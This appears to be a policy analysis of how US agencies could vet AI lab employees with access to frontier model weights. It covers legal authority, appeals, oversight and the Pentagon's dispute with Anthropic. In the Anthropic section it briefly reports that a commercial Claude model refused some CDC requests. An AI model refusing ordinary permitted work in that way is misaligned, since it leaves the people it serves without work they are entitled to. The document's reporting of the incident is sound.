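Suppose a classified report describes how a foreign intelligence service persuades engineers to carry data out of AI labs. A lab's security chief needs the details to improve the lab's defences. An engineer who handles the weights probably needs only the resulting rule, such as a ban on personal storage devices. CISA could honestly nominate the security chief and a few colleagues. To nominate hundreds of engineers, it would have to exaggerate what they needed to know and then trust them all with the classified details.

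The programme is also small. The 3,000 lab staff in the earlier cost example would equal more than five years of the requests CISA expected, and the 500 people with the closest access to the weights would nearly double one year's intake. CISA would struggle to expand, since by June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon.

The investigation would also normally be too shallow for people who can move raw weights. Executive Order 13549 limits access to the Secret level unless the sponsoring agency finds that someone needs more, and a Secret-level investigation is less thorough than the one Just Security proposes for these people.

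If DHS refused the US engineer a clearance, the engineer would miss the briefings but could go straight back to work on the weights.

The US engineer could qualify after moving into a security job at the lab or joining the information technology council. The programme grants clearances, which are reserved for citizens, so no job would make the foreign engineer eligible.

### What OPM controls

OPM sets the rules for deciding whether someone is suitable for a federal job, fit to work for a contractor, or eligible for an identity card for federal buildings and computer systems. None of these decisions involves classified information. Congress let the President regulate entry to the civil service, and presidents have passed much of that power to OPM through executive orders.

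Section 1304 of title 5 of the U.S. Code gives the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) less authority than a sponsor would need. It requires OPM to carry out loyalty investigations for a short list of posts named in other statutes. It also gives OPM a revolving fund, which would make it easier to bill for the vetting because OPM can charge for investigations and keep the money. But OPM can use the fund only for work it already has authority to do. It also no longer has a large force of investigators, because they moved to the Defense Department.

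All three kinds of decision concern people who work for the government or use its property. OPM can help determine how an agency judges a contractor who repairs its network, but not how OpenAI decides who may access model weights. If the two engineers spent months in a federal building installing a model, both would probably need identity cards. The foreign engineer could get one, since the cards don't require citizenship. But the minimum check for a card is fairly light and is meant to protect the building.

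### Enrolling lab staff in the AI reserve

In section 5(b) of NSPM-11, Trump gave OPM's director, Scott Kupor, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, in coordination with Homeland Security. Its members would be people outside government who could help with AI and national security when needed. OPM has to start this work, whereas the help with vetting in section 4(c) is optional. Horizon describes the reserve as a vetted pool of experts, although the memorandum doesn't mention vetting them.

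The deadline was 3 October 2026, and OPM does not appear to have announced any members, rules or budget since then. Its closest existing programme is the US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for limited periods. The Tech Force had taken on about 500 engineers by mid-November (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). According to *US Tech Force*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the programme's target is 1,000 a year, and OPM recruits these people but other agencies hire and pay them. If the reserve worked the same way, the sponsor would be the agency that wanted an engineer's help, not OPM.

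The Institute for Law & AI has published a more detailed design for a pool of experts whom the government would vet and clear in advance, train together and call up in a crisis. They would serve as Special Government Employees, a legal category for people who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. The institute suggests that the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or NIST could house the pool, but does not list OPM. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress create a part-time reserve for the Tech Force.

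Enrolment on these terms would give the government a lawful reason to vet lab staff. The vetting orders require that a person be seeking to work for the executive branch, and someone applying for even a short federal appointment meets that requirement. The agency could request criminal records to judge the applicant's fitness, and could promise confidentiality to former colleagues who spoke to investigators. It is not clear that the agency could do either for an engineer who works only on a commercial model.

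However, the agency would be deciding whether to let the US engineer into the reserve. If it found that the engineer had hidden a debt to a foreign business partner, it could turn the engineer away. It could tell the lab the result only with the engineer's written consent, and even then federal vetting rules would keep the investigative file from the lab.

The reserve would also miss many of the people who have access to weights. The institute divides the experts a crisis might require into eight groups, from model testers to specialists in governing risk. A technician who maintains a lab's servers might have access to the weights but no skill the government wanted. The reserve might also recruit university researchers who have never had access to a lab's weights. Some lab staff would be reluctant to join because they own stock or options in their employer, and federal conflict-of-interest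 law restricts people from working on matters that affect their own finances. Kupor has not ruled out such conflicts in his plans to bring private-sector workers into government, according to *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026).

### Service as a pretext for vetting

OPM could avoid the mismatch by enrolling everyone who can copy a frontier model, whether or not it expected to call on them. The reserve would then in effect be a vetting programme. Engineers would apply for government jobs they didn't want, and the government would investigate them without intending to hire them.

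Courts can reject that kind of reasoning. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross defended adding a citizenship question to the census by saying the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court found that this explanation appeared contrived and sent the decision back to the department. An engineer who lost work because of a sham reserve could cite that case. The Privacy Act also limits what an agency may keep, and OPM would find it hard to justify years of financial checks on someone it never planned to call up.

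But the Court did not require officials to have only one motive. If OPM built a real reserve, it would not matter that its vetting also made the labs a little safer. There are also honest reasons to recruit some people who handle weights. The Institute for Law & AI includes the theft of model weights among the crises that might require outside help, and people who know how a lab stores its weights could help investigate a theft. The number of members would be a clue to OPM's purpose. The program would look like a reserve if it had a few dozen engineers who trained regularly with federal agencies, but not if it had 3,000 who never heard from the government after submitting their forms.

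The reserve could also put pressure on engineers to join. Trump did not explain in the memorandum how it would work, and Barbee-Garrett (2026), in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, asked whether joining might become a formal or informal expectation for companies that do business with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. A lab that wanted to please those customers might encourage its staff to enrol. It could even let only reservists handle weights, so an engineer who did not want to serve the government would have to volunteer to keep the same work.

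Only the engineer who is a US citizen has a realistic chance of joining the reserve. Suppose that engineer is an expert on how models are attacked, and a federal agency wants that expertise. The agency could investigate the engineer thoroughly and, if the role required access to secrets, request a clearance. If it also enrolled the engineer in continuous vetting, those checks would give the lab's weights some protection. But the engineer could resign from the reserve at any time and keep the same access at the lab, and the government would then have no further reason to check.

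The foreign engineer would face several barriers. Many of the reserve's tasks would require a clearance. Annual spending laws also restrict which foreigners an agency may pay for work inside the United States, and a temporary work visa usually ties its holder to the employer that applied for it. An agency might find an exception for one outstanding researcher to help with an unclassified problem, but finding exceptions for all the foreign lab staff who can copy a model would be much harder.

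## What would each sponsor do to oversight?

An agency that vetted lab staff would have power over their careers, so someone outside the programme would need to be able to check its work. The agency might also gain power over the labs. If it tested a company's unreleased model and could also cast doubt on the engineers who built it, the company might find it hard to refuse the agency's requests.

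### Who would check the vetters?

Congress oversees all the possible sponsors, and each falls under an inspector general, a government official who audits and investigates the agency. The sponsors differ more in how much the public can see and in how someone can contest a decision to refuse them.

| Sponsor | Main committees | Inspector general | What the public would probably see | Appeal after a refused clearance |
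|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Armed Services | Its own, but the Secretary can block some inquiries | Vetting times and anonymised appeal decisions | For contractors' staff, a hearing before a judge, then an appeal board |
| Energy Department | Senate Energy; House Energy and Commerce; Armed Services for nuclear weapons | Its own | Anonymised appeal decisions | A hearing before a judge, then an appeal panel |
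| CAISSI | Senate Commerce; House Science | Commerce's | Guidelines, but recently no test reports | It has no clearance programme for outsiders |
| BIS | Senate Banking; House Foreign Affairs | Commerce's | Rules and totals, but not individual licences | It grants licences, and only the lab can appeal |
| NSA, the CIA and the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence; also Armed Services for NSA | Each has one, but senior officials can block some inquiries | Very little | Review inside the agency, whose head can decide |
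| FBI | Judiciary; Intelligence | The Justice Department's, but the Attorney General can block some inquiries | Little about individual cases | A Justice Department committee |
| Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Its own, but the Secretary can block some inquiries | Programme rules and privacy notices | Review inside the department |
| OPM | House Oversight; Senate Homeland Security | Its own | Rules and government-wide vetting figures | It has no clearance programme for outsiders |

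By law, the President must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, so they might learn more about a vetting programme at NSA than other committees would about one at Commerce. But they do most of their work in private. If NSA turned down twenty engineers at one lab and none at its main rival, the committees might demand an explanation without the public hearing about it.

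An inspector general could also look for that kind of unequal treatment, though they don't normally overturn decisions about individuals. Some department heads can block an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must be told when they do. The Energy and Commerce secretaries have no comparable general power.

But inspectors general can lose their jobs. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but she didn't reinstate them.

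NSA would be the most secretive sponsor. A 1959 law lets it withhold information about its activities from freedom-of-information requests, so it could refuse to disclose how many engineers it had rejected. The Defense and Energy departments publish appeal decisions with the names removed, so an engineer with family in China could read how judges had treated similar cases before agreeing to an investigation.

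Some secrecy would protect the engineers. If only a dozen people at a lab could move raw weights, a report that the government had rejected one of them might let colleagues identify that person. A sponsor could avoid this by publishing annual totals for all labs together. More broadly, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating AI safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy and civil rights.

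### Appealing against a refused clearance

Executive Order 12968 sets minimum rights for people who are refused a clearance. They get written reasons and, as far as national security allows, the documents behind them. They may hire a lawyer, reply in writing and appear in person. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

Contractors' staff in the Defense Department's system get more than this minimum. Their cases go to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), usually in these steps:

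1. The government sends the person a statement of reasons, which lists each concern, such as an unpaid debt or a brother who works for a foreign ministry.
2. The person answers under oath, normally within 20 days, and can ask for a hearing. Otherwise a judge decides on the documents.
3. At the hearing, a government lawyer presents the case. The person can call witnesses and cross-examine the government's, with exceptions for some confidential sources. Any doubt counts against the person.
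4. The judge issues a written decision.
5. Either side has 15 days to appeal to a three-member board, which looks for legal and factual errors but takes no new evidence.

DOHA's judges work for the department's general counsel, so they are less independent than federal judges. But they don't investigate the cases they decide, and they must explain their reasoning.

The Energy Department's Part 710 process is similar. The person has 20 days to request a hearing, and an administrative judge whose office is separate from the security staff decides the case. The person then has 30 days to appeal to a three-member panel.

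In an intelligence agency, the person can reply and appeal, but normally gets no hearing before an independent judge. The agency's head can make the final decision after hearing from an appeal panel. Any agency head can also withhold a step of this process by certifying that it would harm national security, and intelligence agencies probably have the most reason to do so.

The courts offer limited help to an engineer refused by an intelligence agency, who might have to rely on constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the CIA's dismissal of an electronics technician who had told the agency he was gay. It held that judges could not review the director's decision under ordinary administrative law but could hear the technician's constitutional claims.

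### When no clearance is at stake

Neither engineer could use these routes as they stand, because an unfavourable recommendation about commercial weights would not deny them a clearance.

The Defense Department could fix this most easily, because it could offer both engineers a hearing without creating a new system. DOHA already hears some cases that don't involve clearances, such as those of contractors' staff who can't get the card they need to enter the department's buildings and use its networks. Its rules also let a senior official extend the clearance procedures to other security cases. The department would still need legal authority to vet the engineers.

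Energy also has suitable judges, but Part 710 covers only its nuclear clearances, so the department would have to write a new procedure. OPM's process would probably not help. Applicants for many federal jobs have traditionally been able to appeal a finding of unsuitability to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but a temporary expert in OPM's planned AI reserve might not have that right.

Homeland Security's vetting of port workers is a closer precedent for private workers. When the Transportation Security Administration finds that a port worker is a security threat, the worker can request whatever evidence the agency can release and reply in writing. In some cases the worker can then go before an administrative law judge. The statute behind this vetting covers ports, so Homeland Security couldn't simply extend it to AI labs.

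If there were no formal appeal, an engineer could try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review "final agency action". The government would probably reply that it had only advised the lab, which made the decision, and the lab could reply that it had relied on the government. The engineer might be unable to get either to reconsider the evidence.

A sponsor could promise hearings in its agreement with the lab. But the engineers wouldn't be parties to that agreement and might not be able to enforce it. Even if a judge cleared an engineer, the lab could refuse to restore their access.

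In NSPM-11, Trump promised to respect the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". An agency that read those words as a limit might give foreign staff fewer protections in vetting. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that constitutional and privacy protections also apply to noncitizens, though it was writing about the government's use of AI rather than staff vetting.

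### Would whistleblowers have protection?

Lab employees sometimes warn the public about their employers' technology. Trump announced a series of AI policy changes this autumn after an Anthropic engineer resigned over the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reports. An employee considering a similar warning might fear that a government vetter would treat it as a sign of disloyalty.

One of two measures that protect people in the clearance system is section 3341(j) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which forbids officials from using a clearance decision to punish an employee for a lawful disclosure. The disclosure can concern lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which could include a dangerous AI model. But the employee must make it to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general, not to a newspaper.

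Someone who suspects retaliation can appeal within the agency and then to the Director of National Intelligence's office. The agency can restore the clearance and pay up to $300,000 in damages. The statute doesn't provide for judicial review.

The other measure is Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama issued in 2012. It contains a similar ban and lets an outside panel of three inspectors general review a case. The panel can recommend that the agency reconsider, but the agency's head can refuse.

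Since 2018, section 3341(j) has covered employees of government contractors. It doesn't clearly require an employee to work on the contract, so an engineer at a lab that sells to the Defense Department might be covered. The bigger obstacle is that both measures concern clearances and access to classified information, so neither would cover a retaliatory recommendation to take away someone's access to commercial weights.

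Suppose a colleague of the two engineers held a clearance for a military project and told an inspector general that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials could not lawfully revoke the clearance in retaliation, but neither measure would stop them from advising the lab to take the colleague off its commercial models.

California law forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The law doesn't apply to a federal sponsor, and a lab that acted on official security advice would have a plausible defence. An employee could also claim that the government had violated the First Amendment, but would need evidence of the vetters' motive, which might be in a file the employee wasn't allowed to see.

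### Executive Order 14409 and "covered" models

Some proposals would have the same agency judge a lab's models and its people. NSA is the obvious candidate because it already has the main role in classifying models. Trump gave it that role in Executive Order 14409, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), three days before he issued NSPM-11. The process has four parts:

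1. Treasury, NSA and Homeland Security's CISA develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They consult several other offices, including Commerce through NIST.
2. A developer can ask the government to assess a model it is building.
3. NSA's director decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". He consults the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials, but doesn't have to consult Commerce about an individual model.
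4. The developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

The process is voluntary. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. He also ruled out any right enforceable against the government, and the order provides no appeal for a developer that disagrees with NSA's decision.

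The rejected May draft would have allowed up to 90 days' access and left Commerce out of the consultations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version therefore gave the civilian side a role in the consultations but no power to decide.

The White House has not published the framework, which it says it finished designing by the August deadline, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. Keeping the tests secret has a reasonable case, because detailed tests of offensive hacking could help attackers improve their own systems. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether NSA treats companies alike. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration which agencies would make these decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how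 developers could appeal.

A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the double role NSA has even without vetting lab staff, which is to help set the classified test and then decide which models meet it. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres do the technical assessments, at an estimated cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year, while NSA keeps the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

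### The case for a civilian evaluator

Horizon reports that OpenAI and others want a civilian agency to do the evaluations, and that industry pushed to preserve CAISI's role. One reason to prefer a civilian agency is that NSA might want to use the models it assesses. NSA gathers foreign intelligence, and its director also leads US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations online. A model that finds hidden software flaws could endanger American companies but also be valuable to NSA. A civilian evaluator would have less interest in using it and could more easily publish its methods.

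The civilian centre, CAISI, also has support outside industry. Senator Budd, a Republican, argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026), which he also sent to the NSA's director, that more research by CAISI would strengthen American AI development. But CAISI now reports informally to the White House, so a civilian evaluator would not necessarily be independent.

### Should one agency judge both models and people?

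Suppose a lab plans to release a model in two weeks and NSA asks for the full 30 days to examine it. The lab can lawfully refuse. But if NSA were also vetting three of the lab's most important engineers, the lab might agree to the delay even if nobody had threatened it. Continuous vetting would make this worse, because NSA could reopen an engineer's case at any time.

The conflict could also make an agency too lenient. NSA might be slow to conclude that a lab had a serious insider problem after approving hundreds of its staff. Combining the roles would put more sensitive information in one place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that storing details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. An agency that also held the engineers' financial and family records would be even more attractive to them.

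Supporters of a single agency can reasonably reply that NSA could put together three facts: a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, a foreign intelligence service wants it, and certain engineers can copy it. If three agencies each held one of those facts, they might not connect them in time. A vetter outside NSA might focus on staff who handled last year's model because it didn't know how dangerous the new one was. Combining the roles would also make one agency clearly responsible if an engineer stole the weights.

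Some federal agencies already oversee companies and also have a role in vetting their staff. DCSA judges whether a defence contractor can protect secrets and whether its employees can be trusted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power plants and sets the vetting rules for their workers. Neither arrangement is obviously improper, and both rely on published standards and some form of review for people who are turned down.

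An agency that evaluates models need not always be barred from vetting lab staff. Combining the two roles is most dangerous when both kinds of decision are secret and neither the lab nor the engineer has a real appeal, which would be the likely result at NSA. The benefits of using a single agency come mostly from shared information, which doesn't require the same officials to make both decisions. For example, NSA could tell another sponsor which models needed the most protection without learning which engineers had debts.

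### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

Critics of government vetting can point to cases where a dispute with a lab seems to have affected other decisions. One is Collin Burns's removal as CAISI director in April 2026 over his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. SecureWorld reports that he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic equity to take the job.

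Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* reports a milder account from a Commerce official, who thanked Burns and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". The department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. But MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

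The White House could have been legitimately concerned about a conflict of interest, because Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models while that company was suing the government. But selling or giving up equity is a normal way to reduce such a conflict. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and no objection to that appears in the accounts of his removal.

Burns's removal shows that the White House was willing to overrule Commerce because of someone's connection to a particular lab. It isn't evidence of corrupt vetting, because none of these accounts suggests that a background check had found anything against him. But if vetters counted a connection to Anthropic as a risk, everyone who works there would start at a disadvantage.

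### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The larger dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department asked Anthropic to let it use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

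DCSA, part of Hegseth's department, had already vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth now threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. He also raised the opposite possibility of declaring it essential to national security and forcing it to provide its services.

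On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. His department then issued formal designations under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

The government had serious reasons for concern. A military that depends on a model needs to know it will work during a war, and AI companies can train their models to refuse certain tasks. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Its lawyers also cited an incident in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

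Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, with a temporary order in March and a final decision on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had not first given it a fair chance to respond. The government's official justification was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and relied instead on a loss of "trust" caused partly by the company's statements to the press.

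The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing how the military obtained AI during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

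The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The statute before Judge Lin requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse tasks could count as manipulation even if Anthropic meant well. He and Judge Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the department's fears but said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

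Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think Congress meant to let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its own restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling could make almost any government contractor a supply-chain risk (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by that date. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably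 agree to rehear the case.

### What the dispute means for vetting

DCSA's approval didn't protect Anthropic once the company fell out with the Defense Department's leaders. Officials could answer that DCSA had checked whether the company could protect secrets, while Hegseth was asking whether its model would work in a war. But Judge Lin noted that the department had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, several days after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures. A sponsor within the department would need to show labs that its leaders couldn't override its vetters this way.

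Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, what a company does to its product matters more than why. If a sponsor applied the same reasoning to individuals, its adjudicators could also treat safety researchers as security risks for training models to refuse requests, which is part of their job. Nobody appears to have proposed this, but a sponsor could rule it out in its written standards.

Choosing a sponsor outside the Pentagon would help only partly. Trump's February instruction covered all agencies, and in June Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened those controls after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. That was a real security reason, but a source familiar with the administration's thinking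 also complained that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences". Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that NSA joined the technical talks that followed.

Dividing vetting between agencies could therefore stop any one of them from using an engineer's file to win an argument about a model. It would offer much less protection if the White House were pressuring all of them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton and Scott Kupor, either of whom might set the standards for lab vetting.

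There appears to be no public evidence that any official has used a background check to pressure a lab. The risk is hard to measure because no programme for lab staff exists yet and this kind of pressure would be difficult to see. The government announced its measures against Anthropic on social media, and the company could afford to fight them in two courts. But an engineer who lost access to a model after a confidential recommendation might not know there was anything to challenge.

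## What would Congress have to write, and could the work be divided?

In *Schneider v. Smith*, the 1968 case about the marine engineer who wouldn't discuss his politics, Justice Fortas wrote that Congress could authorise an appropriate programme for screening merchant seamen. Congress authorised one in 2002, and ships' crews now need the same credential as dock workers to move around secure areas unescorted. The government checks applicants before issuing it.

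Congress has passed similar laws for other private workers whose jobs require no clearance. Four provisions of the U.S. Code are the most useful models for AI labs:

- *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks*, section 2169 of title 42, covers staff at civilian nuclear plants.
- *Transportation worker identification credentials*, section 70105 of title 46, covers ports and ships.
- *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, section 262a of title 42, covers people who handle dangerous pathogens.
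- *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program*, section 622 of title 6, covered high-risk chemical plants until it lapsed in July 2023.

### How the four laws compare

| | Nuclear plants | Ports and ships | Pathogens | Chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a check | People with unescorted access to a plant or certain radioactive material, or with access to protected security information | People with unescorted access to secure areas | People whom a laboratory says need to handle a listed agent | Staff and unescorted visitors in restricted areas |
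| Who runs it | The Attorney General, through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Attorney General, at Homeland Security's request | The Attorney General | CISA, for terrorist ties |
| Records | Criminal history | Criminal and immigration databases, plus international and national security ones where relevant | Criminal, immigration and national security databases | The terrorist watchlist |
| What disqualifies | The statute has no list | Listed crimes, some immigration problems, or a terrorism risk | Being a "restricted person"; the agency may also refuse suspected terrorists and foreign agents | The statute has no list |
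| Who pays | The employer | The worker, through fees | The access rules set no fee | The vetting clause sets no fee |
| What the employer learns | It may receive the results | Only whether the worker got the credential | Whether the worker may have access | What it needs to comply |
| How to contest a refusal | The worker can correct and explain the record before a final decision | An appeal with a hearing; a judge reviews refused waivers | Review by the department, then by a court | A process for correcting inaccurate information |

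All four laws rely on database searches, and no investigator interviews former colleagues or asks about payments from abroad. A law that had DCSA fully investigate lab staff would therefore be more intrusive than any of them.

Only the pathogen law deals directly with suspected spies. It lets the agency refuse anyone whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of a foreign power. The port law permanently bars convicted spies, but its more general ground for refusal is terrorism risk. An engineer whom the FBI suspected of working for a foreign intelligence service but had never charged might therefore pass the port check and fail the pathogen check.

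None of the four limits access to US citizens. The port law provides for a check of a foreign worker's immigration status and allows the government to refuse anyone it could deport, but a foreign engineer with a valid visa and a clean record could qualify.

The laws differ most on what the employer may learn about a worker. A nuclear plant can see a worker's criminal record, while a port employer learns only whether the worker passed. The port rule suits AI labs better where the concern comes from intelligence files, and it spares the engineer some embarrassment. But a lab that knows only the result can't judge whether the concern has anything to do with copying model weights.

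### Chemical plants since 2023

The lapsed chemical programme is the closest parallel to a case where a lab and its staff both want government help. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Personnel Surety Program* explains that plants had to check identity, criminal history, the right to work and terrorist ties. They couldn't check for terrorist ties on their own because they have no access to the watchlist.

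In July 2023 CISA was vetting about 9,000 names a month under CFATS, its security programme for chemical plants. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The vetting stopped, and CISA later estimated that plants had made decisions about some 36,000 employees over four months without it.

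GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026), published in September, urges Homeland Security to offer plants options for voluntary vetting. Legis1 reports that in May, almost three years after the lapse, CISA was still exploring whether its general responsibilities towards the chemical industry gave it a legal basis for vetting. This delay suggests that a broad duty to protect an industry is a weak legal basis for vetting its staff, even when employers want it.

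The programme found more than ten people with possible terrorist ties in its lifetime. That is few for so many searches, though one attacker at a chemical plant could kill many people, and the checks may have deterred others from applying. An expiry date at least makes Congress reconsider whether a programme is worth the intrusion. But if a programme for AI labs lapsed, continuous vetting would end while the engineers still had access to the weights.

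### The clauses a law for AI labs would need

Congress would have to decide whether labs could opt out. NSPM-11 envisages companies taking part voluntarily, and a voluntary law could open federal checks to labs that asked for them, but it would miss any lab that didn't ask. A compulsory law would cover every lab but would need penalties. The pathogen law's maximum civil penalty for a company is $500,000 per violation, which would do little to deter a frontier lab.

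Congress wouldn't have to define an advanced model from scratch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill on AI safety, would apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It also defines model weights and sets spending thresholds for the companies that build the models. A vetting law could use those definitions and specify which jobs it covers.

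The following clauses would give an agency the five permissions it needs to vet a private employee.

| Clause | Permission | Possible model |
|---|---|---|
| Define the models and the jobs that need vetting | Mission | The FRONTIER Act for models; the pathogen law's test of "legitimate need" for people |
| Name one agency to make the decision | Mission | Pathogen law |
| List the grounds for refusal and exclude political opinions | Mission | Pathogen law, for foreign agents |
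| Provide notice, a chance to reply and an appeal | Mission | Port law |
| Limit what the files contain, who sees them and how long they last | Keeping files | Nuclear law, for limits on use |
| Open criminal, immigration, FBI and intelligence records for this purpose | Access to records | Pathogen law |
| Let the agency give the lab a yes or no | Telling the lab | Port law |
| Charge the lab and let the agency keep the fee | Money | Nuclear law |
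| Let the agency pay DCSA to investigate | Money | None of the four |

The appeal clause belongs with the mission because, under *Greene v. McElroy*, a programme with fair hearings needs less explicit authority.

Congress would also need to write the grounds for refusal carefully. The nuclear law forbids a final decision based solely on an arrest that ended in acquittal or dropped charges, or on an arrest more than a year old with no known outcome. An AI law could add a similar rule against rejecting someone solely for their birthplace or relatives abroad. It could also relax the clearance rules on past drug use.

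The records clause would have to add the protection of AI models to the purposes listed in section 9101 of title 5. If Commerce were the sponsor, the clause would also have to add Commerce to the agencies named in that section. The clause on files should also cover staff on temporary visas, whom the Privacy Act does not cover.

Even an explicit fee clause might not guarantee funding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can keep part of its fees only "to the extent approved in appropriation Acts", so an agency sponsoring a lab programme under the same wording would still depend on Congress each year.

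Two smaller provisions are worth copying. Chemical plants had to accept a valid credential from another federal screening programme, and a lab could accept an engineer's existing Top Secret clearance instead of ordering a second investigation. Under the port law, Homeland Security must waive most disqualifications if the employer makes other security arrangements that the department accepts. A lab could, for example, let an engineer who failed vetting run experiments on a system from which nobody could copy the weights. The engineer would keep a job, and the government would have less reason to fear being too strict or too lenient.

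### Dividing the work among agencies

No existing agency has the right mission, the investigators, the secret files and an independent appeal process, but a law could combine several agencies' strengths. A civilian office, perhaps in Commerce, could be the sponsor:

1. The sponsor defines which jobs need vetting, and the lab gives it the names of the people who hold them.
2. Each engineer completes a questionnaire. The sponsor orders an investigation from DCSA and pays for it with the lab's fee.
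3. The FBI and the intelligence agencies search their files and report any matches to the sponsor.
4. The sponsor decides. It tells the lab yes or no and gives the engineer as many of the reasons as secrecy allows.
5. An engineer who is turned down can appeal to judges outside the sponsor.

The pathogen programme already works roughly this way. A laboratory decides who needs access, an FBI group runs the electronic check, and the health or agriculture department approves or refuses the person, according to eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* and the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The laboratory must resubmit the names at least every five years. The pathogen programme has no field investigation, so DCSA's part in an AI lab programme would be new.

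This arrangement would solve several of the legal problems that rule out a single sponsor. DCSA would have the customer its rules require. The FBI would have a reason to run routine name checks on people it doesn't suspect. The CIA could search its own files without taking on a security function inside the United States, and NSA wouldn't need to hold the engineers' financial records. The labs would also deal with a civilian office.

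But every transfer between agencies would lengthen a process that already takes months. DCSA might finish an investigation and then wait for an FBI analyst to work out whether a match referred to the same person. An intelligence agency might need weeks to decide how much of a sensitive report it could share.

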